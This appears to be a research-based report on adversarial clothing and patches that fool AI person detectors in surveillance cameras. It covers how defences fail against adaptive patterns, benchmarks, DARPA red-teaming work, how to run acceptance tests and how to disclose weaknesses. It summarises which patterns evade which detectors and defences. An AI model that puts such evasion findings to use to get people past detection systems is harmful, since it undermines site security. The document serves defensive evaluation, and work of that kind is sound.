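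Shared software also gives attackers more reason to develop a pattern. Suppose a pattern costs $100,000 to develop and a typical yard holds goods worth $20,000. Developing it to rob a single yard would lose money, but if 1,000 yards use the same detector, the cost is $100 per yard. Baltimore County's schools alone run Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. Even if a pattern works less well at some sites, an attacker could use what they learn at one site to improve the next attempt.

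Raff and colleagues say that hardened models are most useful when attackers have stolen data about the model or can take a product apart to study it. Surveillance can meet the second condition, because anyone who buys a camera that analyses its own video can test patterns on it in private and may be able to extract the model.

Software also lets a site employ fewer people to watch, which is how the chance rose from 10% to 40% in the yard. An owner might first stop having the screens watched continuously, then reduce patrols, and finally send guards only when the software raises an alarm. Each step can look safe if no intruder with an adversarial pattern has yet tried to get in.

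States can afford attacks that would not be worth the expense to a burglar. They can buy the surveillance equipment they expect to face, employ specialists and test designs for months, and getting an aircraft or saboteur past detection may be worth far more to them than the cost. Researchers at Chinese military institutions designed some of the thermal patterns described earlier, which shows interest in the subject but is not evidence that any army uses such patterns.

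Russia may have tried something similar. Satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drones, while others thought they were meant to confuse missiles that recognise targets from images. The second explanation remains unconfirmed. Even if it is correct, the images don't show whether the tyres worked, and covering an aircraft's outline with tyres doesn't require a computed pattern.

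For most sites today, poor camera placement, ordinary missed detections and badly handled alerts are probably larger risks than adversarial patterns. Adversarial patterns could already matter more at an unattended site that a capable attacker has reason to target, especially if many other sites use the same software.

### People who rely on the clothes

A pattern that fails can also harm the person wearing it. Someone who believes a shirt hides her may attend a protest she would otherwise have avoided, or leave her face uncovered, even though the shirt does not prevent a face match.

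Advertising and press reports encourage this belief. The summary of *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* (Ravenscroft, 2026) says the shirt "cannot be detected using AI video systems", although Weckert had not tested it on the Berlin police cameras. Adversarial Apparel calls its shirts "Untraceable" on its *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* page and says they disrupt face recognition, body mapping and object detection.

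A test against only one system can make such claims look better than they are. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tried several products, priced from $8 for a mask to $770 for the most expensive garment. The garments easily evaded one surveillance camera's AI detection, but they did not defeat software that recognises people from their poses.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, also objected on his blog, Schneier on Security (August 2026), that a new version of the software may defeat even a properly tested garment. The wearer would probably not know about the update. The designer Kate Rose conceded to Digital Trends in 2019 that her own shirts might not work "in a couple of years".

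Recorded footage makes this problem worse. If the police keep video of a protest for a year, they can run next year's software on it, so a shirt meant to hide its wearer from detectors has to fool future ones as well as the one in use on the day. "I don’t want people to mistakenly rely on this stuff," Schneier wrote.

Designers and their supporters reply that the clothes are also a protest. Rose sees them as part of a fight against mass surveillance, and Vargas thinks they currently work better as a statement about privacy than as protection. This does not address Schneier's concern about people who rely on the clothes for protection. Adversarial Apparel also calls its shirts "a statement of refusal", but a customer who has read the word "Untraceable" may expect protection as well.

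## Defences and how well they hold

Camera owners, like people who buy adversarial clothing, can make the mistake of relying on protection that worked in one test. Many defences stop the patterns their designers tried but fail against patterns designed to get around them. Researchers check for this with adaptive evaluation, which tests a defence against attackers who know about it.

Most research on physical defences is about changing the model or cleaning up the image before the model receives it. Wei and colleagues count 30 papers on the first approach, 16 on the second and only one on checking the model's output.

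### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes the detector itself harder to fool. Software alters each training picture in the way that most increases the detector's error, and the detector then learns from the altered picture. With *h* for the model and *σ* for the change to the pixels, as before, the aim is to choose the model's parameters *θ* so as to

minimize E[max *L*(*h*(*x* + *σ*), *y*)].

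*L* measures the detector's error on a picture *x* with correct answer *y*. The maximum is over all changes *σ* within a fixed limit, and E is the average over the training pictures.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained a detector on images with small patches added to about half the objects and a very faint disturbance added to the whole picture. They then computed new patterns against the trained detector, so the evaluation was adaptive. The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people.

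| Pattern | Standard training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| KU Leuven patch | 37.3% | 77.6% |
| AdvTexture | 0.2% | 60.2% |
| AdvCaT, which resembles camouflage | 0.3% | 56.4% |

The best earlier method scored 30.5% against AdvTexture. A detector trained on patches alone scored 1.6%, so training against small patches does not make a detector resistant to patterned clothing.

The trained detector needs no extra step for each picture, so it should run at its usual speed. Normally only the vendor can do the retraining, which slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. The protection varies between detectors. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached only 16.8% against AdvTexture. Zhang and colleagues, who filmed clothes in front of a different adversarially trained detector, found that the detector did worse as the wearer moved away. They attribute this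 to its weakness at detecting small objects, which would matter for a camera watching a large yard.

### Finding and masking suspicious patches

Other defences locate areas in each picture that resemble a patch, and usually blank out or smooth those areas before the detector runs. NapGuard, for example, is a separate network trained to draw boxes around patches.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares nine such defences on 11 detectors. In edited pictures, average precision was 31% without a defence. It rose to about 76% with NapGuard and with PAD, which both locate patches, and to 77% with NutNet, which looks for areas unlike those in ordinary images. NapGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet was better at restoring detections. An owner should therefore ask how many people the whole system detects with the defence running.

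PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture. The yard camera would record 750 frames in that time, and the man would have left the yard before PAD finished the first one. In the physical tests, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches. Blanking out a person causes a missed detection, which the defence is supposed to prevent.

Adversarial clothing is harder to defend against than a patch on a board because it has no obvious border against the body, and masking all of it would remove most of the evidence that a person is there. The AdvSerial paper reports that NapGuard flagged its pattern in only 1 of 525 real pictures, compared with 133 for the KU Leuven patch. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, adding NapGuard did not change the miss rate for any of four outfits.

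### When the attacker knows about the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, researchers usually compute a new pattern to defeat the detector and its defence together. Many defences detect a feature that earlier patterns happened to have, such as sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, but a new pattern may work without that feature.

The table compares average precision for Faster R-CNN in two studies. The first column, from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, covers patches designed without regard to the defence. The second, from Li and colleagues, covers patches designed to beat it.

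| Defence | Patch ignores the defence | Patch designed to beat it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 37% |
| NapGuard | 86% | 47% |
| LGS, which smooths sharp changes | 81% | 24% |
| Jedi, which looks for unusually dense detail | 68% | 64% |

The comparison is rough because the studies used different sets of patches, but NapGuard lost most of its benefit and LGS did worse than no defence. Jedi lost little, perhaps because patches without dense detail are also weaker. Even so, none of the ten defences without adversarial training, including Jedi, scored above 6% against AdvTexture clothing in the second study.

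Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences on film, and the table gives the miss rates for five of them. Without a defence, the detector missed the wearer of either outfit in 96% of frames. The three versions in the last column were the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and one that limits unusually strong signals inside the network.

| Defence | Outfit designed against the undefended detector | Outfit designed against three versions |
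|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD, which looks for dense detail and sharp changes | 25% | 70% |
| LGS | 28% | 83% |
| Jedi | 79% | 88% |
| NapGuard | 96% | 96% |

The second outfit defeated IDBD and LGS, although the researchers had not designed it to beat either. An attacker may therefore not need to know exactly which defence a site uses. A third outfit, designed against the adversarially trained detector alone, hid its wearer from that detector in 77% of frames. Only two people wore the clothes, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

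Jedi had the best digital score of the nine defences against the second outfit but came only fifth on film. This result weakens Li and colleagues' argument that digital tests are sufficient because patterns usually get weaker when printed.

Some defences, including PAD, held up in adaptive tests. The benchmark attributes PAD's result to its complexity, which makes it hard to compute an adversarial pattern against it. PAD could still fail if somebody finds a better way to do the computation.

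### Provable guarantees for small patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can defeat it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides such a proof for detectors. The software splits the picture along vertical and horizontal lines, one line at a time, and runs the detector on each side with the other blanked out. If a line does not cross the attacker's patch, one side contains none of the patch, so the attacker cannot affect what the detector finds there.

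The guarantee in their main tests covers one square patch that takes up 1% of the picture. It applies to a particular object in a particular picture. Whatever the patch shows, and wherever the attacker puts it within a stated region, the system will output a box *b′* with the correct label such that

area(*b* ∩ *b′*) / area(*b*) > *T*,

where *b* is the object's true box. The researchers set *T* to 0, so any overlap at all counts as finding the object.

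On a standard photo dataset with 20 kinds of object, the proof held for 68% of objects when the patch was far from them, 55% when it was close, and only 22.5% when it could overlap the object's box, as a worn pattern always does. These figures are for the better of two detectors, at a setting where it normally finds 80% of objects. That detector's average precision on ordinary pictures fell only from 93.9% to 92.6%.

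The yard shows why overlap is so difficult. In a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a patch covering 1% of the area is 144 pixels square. When the man is 10 metres away, 144 pixels corresponds to 1.5 metres, so the patch could cover nearly all of him and leave too little for the detector to find.

The method also needs at least 60 detector runs per picture, or 1,500 a second for the yard camera. Its proof does not guarantee the best average performance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports an average precision of 69% to 71% for ObjectSeeker and 86% to 87% for NutNet against a single ordinary patch.

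Guarantees are stronger for image classifiers. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that for 75.5% of the images in a large test set, no square patch covering 2% of the picture can change the correct answer. The previous best was 62.1%. The software has to know the patch size beforehand to cover every possible position with masks, and the classifier has to examine a separate copy of the picture for each mask. By the paper's formula, one complete layer takes 196 masks at this patch size, and the six layers used in the tests take 1,176.

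*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) explains that some certified defences guarantee only a warning. DetectorGuard, an earlier defence of this kind for detectors, gave false warnings on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean pictures when Xiang and colleagues tested it. Even at 1.4%, a site checking one frame a second would get about 1,200 false warnings a day from each camera.

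### Checking for consistency over time

A consistency check examines a person's path over many frames and issues a warning if something implausible happens, such as someone vanishing in the middle of an open yard. It needs little extra computation if the tracker already stores the path. But people also disappear from view behind posts or in crowds, so a strict check will raise false alarms.

PercepGuard, designed for self-driving vehicles, checks whether an object moves in a way that fits its label. According to *FlyTrap* (2025), it detected 99% of attacks in its original evaluation, with a false alarm rate of 5%. *FlyTrap* also tested PercepGuard against the paper's own attack on drones that follow people, which kept the error consistent from frame to frame. The attack evaded PercepGuard at every threshold tested, even at thresholds where ordinary tracks set off the alarm.

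The most encouraging result for surveillance is the simulated test of QDTrack, where AdvSerial clothing did not lengthen the longest run of missed frames. Sparse4D-v3, a driving system that builds a 3D view from several cameras and successive frames, missed 66% of targets with the AdvSerial pattern and 36% without it. An older T-shirt pattern raised the miss rate almost as much, to 65%, so this weakness does not depend on the newest designs.

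A check on paths also has nothing to examine if the pattern prevents a path from starting.

### Comparing sensors or models

A system can compare the results from two sensors or two detectors, then either combine them or warn that they disagree. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal images as a sign of attack, but give no measurements of how well this works. How much protection a second sensor adds also depends on whether it can raise the alarm alone.

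The clothing trial by Zhang and colleagues allows an estimate of how well two detectors would work together. The estimate assumes that the yard runs the standard and adversarially trained versions of Faster R-CNN side by side and accepts a detection from either. The pair would miss the man in at most 5% of frames if he wore the outfit designed for the standard version, but in 61% to 65% if he wore the one designed for three versions.

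Even then, the two detectors would disagree in at least 31% of frames, which could prompt someone to look. The trial did not measure how often they disagree about ordinary scenes, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Running both would also take roughly twice as much computation.

### Measures that need no new model

Experiments directly support better lighting as a defence. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports physical tests at five light levels, in which patches became less effective and defences worked better as the light increased. Good light also helps the detector find people in ordinary clothes, so the owner benefits even if no one attacks.

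The evidence that a second camera angle helps is indirect. In the same tests, defences did worst when the patch faced within 30 degrees of the camera, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A person with a pattern on their chest cannot face two cameras at once if the cameras are set at right angles. Clothes with the pattern printed all over reduce this advantage, although most defences in the trial by Zhang and colleagues still did best on side views of the wearer. Neither study tested two cameras together.

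An alert on unexplained motion would compare the picture with an image of the empty yard and report any large moving object that the detector has not labelled. It does not need to recognise a person, so a pattern designed to disrupt recognition should have little effect. But it would also react to foxes, shadows and swaying branches, which cause the false alarms that person detectors are meant to reduce. The clothing trials did not include such an alert, so its benefit against patterns is plausible but unmeasured.

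Human review of alerts does not catch missed detections, so somebody would have to watch other footage as well. A guard who watched a random 5% of the yard's footage would have about a 5% chance of seeing any given moment of the crossing. Sending the guard clips of unexplained motion would improve those odds, if there were few enough clips to watch properly.

### Do updates defeat old patterns?

After an incident, a vendor can retrain the software on footage of the pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* provides the best evidence that this helps. It retrained three patch finders on a large, varied collection and tested them on two clothing patterns left out of it. With NapGuard, average precision against an early T-shirt pattern rose from 50% to 71%. Against the other pattern, it rose from 4% to 71% with one patch finder but only from 18% to 22% with another.

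That collection had 56,400 training images, whereas a single incident might supply a few seconds of footage of one jacket. According to the benchmark, defences trained on a narrow range of patterns may not recognise others. Retraining on one incident could therefore work against the same jacket but fail against a different design.

Schneier's warning that a software update may defeat a garment is therefore well founded, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that updates soon defeat any fixed pattern. An update that isn't aimed at patterns may leave them working, as Wu and colleagues found when they retrained detectors, or it may happen to make the detector resistant, as with YOLOv12n.

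Adding a defence can also make a system easier to fool. One of the outfits that Zhang and colleagues filmed hid its wearer from the undefended detector in 78% of frames, and in 97% when they added the defence Jedi. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with an earlier form of adversarial training. When they designed patches against each version of the detector FCOS, its average precision was 54% without the training and 30% with it.

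A vendor's defence against one adversarial pattern may make another more effective. After an update, neither the system's owner nor someone wearing an older adversarial shirt can tell how well the old patterns work without testing them again.

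## How to test a system before it is installed

An owner has the most influence over a vendor before paying, so that is the best time to find out what a system misses. Testing doesn't require expertise in neural networks. Volunteers cross the site in different clothes while the complete system runs, and the owner records whether a guard learns of each crossing in time to act.

### State the task and the likely attackers

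The owner of the yard might require that, between six in the evening and six in the morning, at least 95% of people who cross the yard trigger an alarm that a guard acknowledges within 30 seconds, with no more than three false alarms a night. Without the limit on false alarms, a vendor could pass by lowering the confidence threshold until every animal triggered an alarm too.

The owner then lists who might try to get in. At a builder's yard, it might be someone with a hood and a blanket, or someone who has bought a patterned shirt online. At a power station, it might be someone who has bought the same camera and practised in front of it. The test should include methods each of them could plausibly use.

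In 2025 DARPA announced SABER, a programme to build a red team for the US military's AI systems. A red team is a group that imitates an attacker with the owner's permission. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the team will receive different amounts of information about each system to show how much inside knowledge helps. The yard's owner could likewise run one round with testers who know nothing about the system and another with testers who know its settings. If only the second group gets through, the site's security depends on keeping those settings secret.

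### Test the complete product at its real settings

Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". He lists other weak points, including the sensors, the data links and the surroundings. For the yard, this means testing the actual camera at its final height, with the compression, threshold, alert rule and network connection it will use every night. The owner should record these settings and not let the vendor adjust them between crossings.

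For each crossing, the owner records how far the information travelled. The table shows invented results for 100 crossings in ordinary clothes.

| Stage | Crossings that reached it |
|---|---|
| The detector found the person in at least one frame | 98 |
| The tracker formed a path long enough for the alert rule | 93 |
| The rule raised an alarm | 92 |
| The alarm reached the guard's phone | 84 |
| The guard acknowledged it within 30 seconds | 79 |

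A vendor could truthfully advertise 98% detection for this system, but it achieved 79% at the last stage, where the owner required 95%. The largest loss came between the alarm and the phone, and a better detector would not reduce it. The logs should also include the tracking measures described earlier, such as the longest run of missed frames, because they help explain why a crossing failed.

The guards on duty should not know when the crossings will take place, or they will watch the screens more closely than usual. But a supervisor and the local police need to know, or officers could handcuff a volunteer creeping through the yard at night, as they handcuffed the student at Kenwood High School.

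### Compare matched crossings

The same volunteers should walk the same routes in each of several outfits, so that the owner can separate a pattern's effect from the system's ordinary misses.

| What the volunteer wears or does | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | How often the system misses anybody |
| Plain clothes with the same cut as the patterned ones | How much of the effect comes from shape and coverage |
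| A simple covering, such as a blanket or umbrella, or an unusual way of moving | Whether an intruder needs a pattern at all |
| Clothes with an already published pattern | Whether an attack that anyone can copy works on this product |

Testers should randomize the order of crossings in ordinary and patterned clothes so that a change in light, such as dusk, doesn't coincide with the change of clothes. The gaps between crossings must be longer than any delay the product imposes between alerts.

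The owner can compare the outfits by subtracting the failure rate without a pattern from the rate with one, a difference that *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calls the attack gain. Another method comes from *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for patches on road signs. It takes the signs that the detector found without a patch and measures the share that the detector missed or mislabelled with one.

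Suppose 100 volunteers each cross once in plain clothes and once in patterned ones. The system misses 10 of the plain crossings and 30 of the patterned ones, including 6 volunteers it misses both times. The raw miss rate with the pattern is 30%, and the attack gain is 20 percentage points. Of the 90 volunteers detected in plain clothes, the system misses 24 in patterned ones, so the success rate under the REAP definition is 27%. The raw rate best measures the risk from an intruder in that outfit, while the other two better measure what the pattern contributes.

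Testing with published patterns shows only the minimum risk. If one of them works, an unskilled intruder could use it at the site. A new pattern may succeed even if all the published ones fail, especially if the vendor trained the software on them. Owners who expect capable attackers therefore also need an adaptive evaluation, in which testers design attacks against the specific system. This usually requires specialists and the vendor's cooperation.

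### Vary distance, angle, light and crowding together

Testing one condition at a time can be misleading because the conditions interact. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed them from many positions. From less than a metre away, the patches fooled an image classifier in 63% of photos taken almost straight on and in 0.2% taken from more than 45 degrees to the side. Between 1 and 3 metres, the rates were 61% almost straight on and 67% from the side. A tester who varied the angle only at close range would conclude that patches rarely work from the side. With only seven objects, part of the difference may be due to which ones were photographed at each position.

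The number of combinations grows quickly. Three distances, three directions, day and night, and an empty and a busy yard make 36 combinations, and four outfits raise that to 144. Testing each combination with 30 crossings would require 4,320 crossings, or 144 hours at two minutes per crossing.

The owner can save work by spreading the test crossings randomly over all the conditions, then running more in the few where the system did worst. The worst conditions matter more than the average because an intruder can choose a foggy night or the far corner of the yard. Some of these conditions will have looked bad only by chance, so the owner should judge them by the new crossings alone.

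Busy scenes need separate trials because people who overlap can cause tracking errors even when the detector works well. Volunteers can cross in pairs or walk behind a group while the owner checks whether the system raises an alarm for the right person.

### How many crossings are enough?

Suppose volunteers cross the yard 30 times and the system catches them every time. This does not show that it never misses. If its true miss rate is *p* and the crossings are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

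(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 30 crossings, *p* is about 10%, so the owner can say with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about one person in ten. For 300 crossings, *p* is about 1%.

The same reasoning shows how many crossings the owner needs if the system is allowed a few misses.

| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Crossings with no misses | Crossings with one miss | Crossings with two misses |
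|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The owner should choose a row and a column before the test starts. If the owner plans 59 crossings, sees a miss and adds more crossings until the result looks better, the test no longer has 95% confidence.

Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good systems. A system that misses one person in 200 has a 78% chance of missing at least one in 300 crossings. Allowing a miss or two and running more crossings is fairer to the vendor but takes the owner more time.

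Comparisons between outfits also need large numbers of people, because a small test can show a large difference by chance. If the system misses 1 of 30 people in plain clothes and 4 of 30 in patterned clothes, the miss rate is four times as high with the pattern. Even if the pattern had no effect, four or more of the five people missed would be in patterned clothes about 18% of the time.

Hingun and colleagues also complain that studies of physical attacks usually use samples too small for statistical conclusions. Many papers report thousands of frames, which makes their samples seem large enough.

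Frames from one video are not independent trials, because the person, clothes and light barely change between them. If the detector finds a man in frame 100, it will probably find him in frame 101, so the second frame adds little information. If he walks across the camera's view ten times, at 250 frames per crossing, the test produces 2,500 frames. If the detector finds him in all of them, treating each frame as a separate trial would put the miss rate below 0.12% with 95% confidence, while treating each crossing as one trial would only put it below 26%.

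A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent trials that the frames are worth:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

*N* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number per crossing, and *r* measures how similar results within a crossing are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for complete agreement. The 2,500 frames are equivalent to about 20 independent trials if *r* = 0.5, and to 10 if *r* = 1.

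Crossings can also be similar to each other. If one volunteer crosses 300 times on one dry evening, the owner learns a lot about that person in those conditions but much less about tall people, children or rain. It is better to use many volunteers on several nights and to report the number of people and nights alongside the number of crossings.

### What published tests cover

Running hundreds of crossings is expensive, so an owner may ask whether published results could replace some of them. Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange existing tests of physical attacks in five ordered stages. The examples in the table come from trials described earlier.

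| Stage | What researchers test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Digital tests | One model, frame by frame, on edited images | The KU Leuven patch pasted into photos |
| 2. Laboratory prints | A printed or worn pattern at short range | The TriPatch tests at up to 1.5 metres |
| 3. Varied conditions | Different distances, cameras and image processing | The full-distance pattern, filmed from 3.5 to 41 metres |
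| 4. Persistence over time | Tracking and identity over many frames | The PapMOT boards that caused identity switches |
| 5. Several sensors | Visible and thermal cameras, and patterns that the wearer can switch on | The heated T-shirts |

Dela Cruz and colleagues say that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five, though they give no count. None of the clothing trials described earlier covers all five. The AdvSerial trial reached the third stage with a real surveillance camera, but its tracking results came from simulation and it did not include a thermal camera.

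An acceptance test also checks whether an alarm reaches a guard, which even a study covering all five stages would not show. The test can start at the third stage because the owner already has the finished product and the site.

### APRICOT: printed patches in public places

Researchers have built several shared test collections to make results from different studies easier to compare. For *APRICOT*, one of the earliest, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) gave 60 printed patches to 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in public places. The resulting 1,011 photos vary naturally in distance, angle and light.

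These patches were designed to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as a person or a suitcase. The table compares patches pasted into images with printed ones, with each detector tested on the patches designed against it.

| Detector | Intended false object, pasted | Intended false object, printed | Any false object, pasted | Any false object, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
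| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |

Patch size explains part of this fall. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, whereas the printed ones typically filled about 2%. Among patches that filled less than 10%, Faster R-CNN detected the intended false object in 7% of pasted cases and 15% of printed ones, so printing did not weaken that effect. However, the share of cases in which it detected any false object still fell from 80% to 41%.

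The figures for detections of any false object may also include mistakes that a harmless poster would cause. Square patches often led to a false "kite" detection, and the collection has no matching photos of plain boards for comparison.

APRICOT is useful for testing software that detects patches, especially now that *Segment and Complete* (2021) has added exact outlines of the patches. It cannot show whether a system would miss an intruder, because its patches create false objects instead of hiding real ones, and its still photos can't be used to test tracking or alarms.

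### REAP: realistic patches on road signs

The REAP benchmark is much larger, with 14,651 road signs in real street photos. Hingun and colleagues measured how each sign was tilted and lit so that software could add a patch with the same tilt and lighting. They checked the method against 44 pairs of photos, each showing a real sign with and without a printed patch.

The researchers then compared REAP with the common shortcut of pasting one clean drawing of a sign onto various backgrounds. The table gives the success rates of 10-by-10-inch patches on a simplified version of the benchmark, which groups signs by shape and size. These rates come from the paper's results table, but its text gives lower ones.

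| Detector | Shortcut | REAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% |
| YOLOF | 89% | 39% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN with adversarial training | 44% | 5% |

The shortcut exaggerated the danger in every case. It also did not reliably show which kinds of sign were most vulnerable, so an owner could not correct the result just by halving it. Lighting made the largest difference. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

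In the full version, which has 100 types of sign, a small patch raised the undefended detectors' miss rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. Two larger patches on each sign raised it to between 50% and 73%.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less dangerous than researchers had believed. But in the full version they designed each patch using only five images, and they acknowledge that more images might help an attacker. Road signs are also flat and rigid, so the results are a poor guide to clothing.

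### AdvScene: rebuilding a real place

Yuan and Zhang's method is closer to what a site owner would want. It builds a 3D model of a real scene from many photos, attaches a patch to an object in the model and renders the scene from new viewpoints. Testers can then map the viewpoints from which the patch works instead of reporting a single success rate.

Yuan and Zhang checked the method against about 305 photos of each of the seven objects. The table also includes a simpler method that bends a flat patch to fit each view and pastes it in.

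| Camera position | Success in real photos | Predicted by pasting | Predicted by AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre, more than 45° to the side | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 metres, within 15° of straight on | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| Over 3 metres, within 15° of straight on | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| Over 3 metres, 15° to 45° to the side | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| All photos | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Yuan and Zhang describe AdvScene's overall result as 99.3% consistent with the real photos because the two success rates, 45.3% and 46.0%, differ by only 0.7 percentage points. However, larger errors cancel out in these overall rates. Beyond 3 metres, where surveillance cameras usually film people, AdvScene overestimated the patches' success by 15 to 17 points.

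The method was then used on 87 other scenes, including 28 driving scenes, with up to 2,457 rendered views of each. Patches that worked from the camera position they were designed for often stopped working when the camera moved. The two detectors also failed in different places, so a map made for one product may not apply to another.

The check against real photos used a classifier rather than a detector, and the objects were signs and household items. The method also leaves out changes in weather, shadows and motion blur. It could help an owner choose which positions to test, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts when a system will miss people who are walking.

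### A screen and cardboard people

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) made physical tests more repeatable by replacing human volunteers with life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. They worked in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed the patches one after another on a digital screen in front of the cut-outs, so the pose and the patch's position stayed exactly the same throughout.

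One study filmed each patch from 2 to 9 metres away, from up to 45 degrees to either side and up to 20 degrees above or below. It recorded the detector's highest score in each frame, then averaged these scores for each patch. The controls were a black screen and a screen of random noise.

The controls were necessary because the detector's confidence in the cut-outs also fell at longer distances when the screen was blank or showed random noise. The patches generally weakened with distance, but their effect jumped sharply and irregularly, even in a room where the researchers controlled nearly everything. A trial at a single distance could therefore give an unusually good or bad result.

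An owner could use this method to compare patterns or software versions quickly. It does not replace tests with people wearing the patterns on their clothes, because the cardboard cut-out can't walk and the screen doesn't fold like cloth. The screen also produces its own light, so it may look different from cloth after dark. A product that responds only to movement might ignore the cut-out, and a thermal camera would not detect any body heat.

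### The tools from DARPA's GARD programme

APRICOT is one of the public tools from GARD, a DARPA programme to defend AI against deception. According to DARPA's *GARD*, common measures of robustness may have little to do with security.

DARPA (2021) describes three other tools. Armory is a virtual testbed that runs the same attacks on different defences, so that researchers can repeat tests and compare results. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models. Google's self-study collection contains defences that its creators know to be broken, so that evaluators can practise finding the faults.

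GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and DefenseScoop (2024) reports that some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. *Armory-library* makes the programme's evaluation methods available to general users.

These tools mainly help people who have access to the model. A vendor can use them before releasing a product, and a buyer can ask for the results. They are less useful to a buyer who can't access the model inside the camera. They also don't test whether an alert reaches the guard.

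DARPA's *SABER* explains that researchers have usually tested attacks in much more controlled conditions than a battlefield, so the risks to systems in use remain largely unknown. The SABER program is meant to go further by having a red team attack complete systems, initially ground vehicles and drones that could be in service within a few years. The team must also consider more than one kind of sensor. If the Pentagon has only recently begun to build this ability for its own equipment, an ordinary buyer should not assume that a camera vendor already has it.

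### When to test again

The result of an acceptance test applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER's exercises as "more than just one-off verifications", and an owner should likewise test in the yard more than once.

Tests by Bagley and colleagues suggest how much a software change can matter. They pasted the KU Leuven patch, designed against YOLOv2, into photos and ran five sizes of YOLOv5 on them. The table shows the average precision for each size, relative to 100% without a patch.

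| Version of YOLOv5 | With the KU Leuven patch | With a random pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 35% | 92% |
| Small | 33% | 94% |
| Medium | 74% | 97% |
| Large | 75% | 86% |
| Extra large | 81% | 88% |

The patch was very effective against the two smallest versions, but against the largest it did only slightly better than random noise. If a vendor replaced the medium version with the small one to save power, the system might work just as well on people in ordinary clothes but be much easier to fool.

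Not every change requires a full test.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Software update, new threshold or new alert rule | Old recordings, then some new crossings in every outfit |
| Camera moved or replaced | Crossings in that camera's view, at all distances and angles |
| New season | Crossings when the light, leaves or temperature differ most from the original test |
| New guards, phones or network equipment | Whether alarms still arrive in time |

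If the product accepts recorded video, the owner can run the footage of the original crossings through the old and new software. The comparison is precise because only the software changes. The owner should withhold some recordings from the vendor, who might otherwise adjust the software to pass on those clips.

People still need to cross the camera's view in new tests, because earlier recordings can't show the effect of a lens that has since become dirty or a lamp that was added later. Seasonal tests matter most for thermal cameras, which may detect people poorly in hot weather.

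### How to report a weakness

Suppose a shirt with a published adversarial pattern gets its wearer past the yard's system in half of all test crossings. The vendor needs to know, because other sites with the same product probably share the weakness, but the same information would also help a burglar.

The owner should first report privately, with enough detail for the vendor to reproduce the result:

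- the software version, camera position and settings
- the number of people, nights and crossings in each outfit
- the number of misses, including those in plain clothes
- the footage and logs, and the garment itself or a way to obtain it

The two sides can then agree on a date for a fix and a public statement. If other customers can protect themselves in the meantime, for instance by restoring a patrol or letting a second sensor raise the alarm on its own, they need to hear about the flaw before that date.

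The public statement can describe the kind of failure, the affected versions, the number of trials and the miss rates. It should leave out the pattern and the exact positions from which it worked. Even if the pattern is already on the internet, few people may know that it defeats this product, so the statement should not link the two until the product is fixed.

There is a case for more openness. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared the field with cryptography, where technology improved because people let others attack it. Buyers also can't judge a vendor's claim that its product resists patterns if the vendor's tests are secret.

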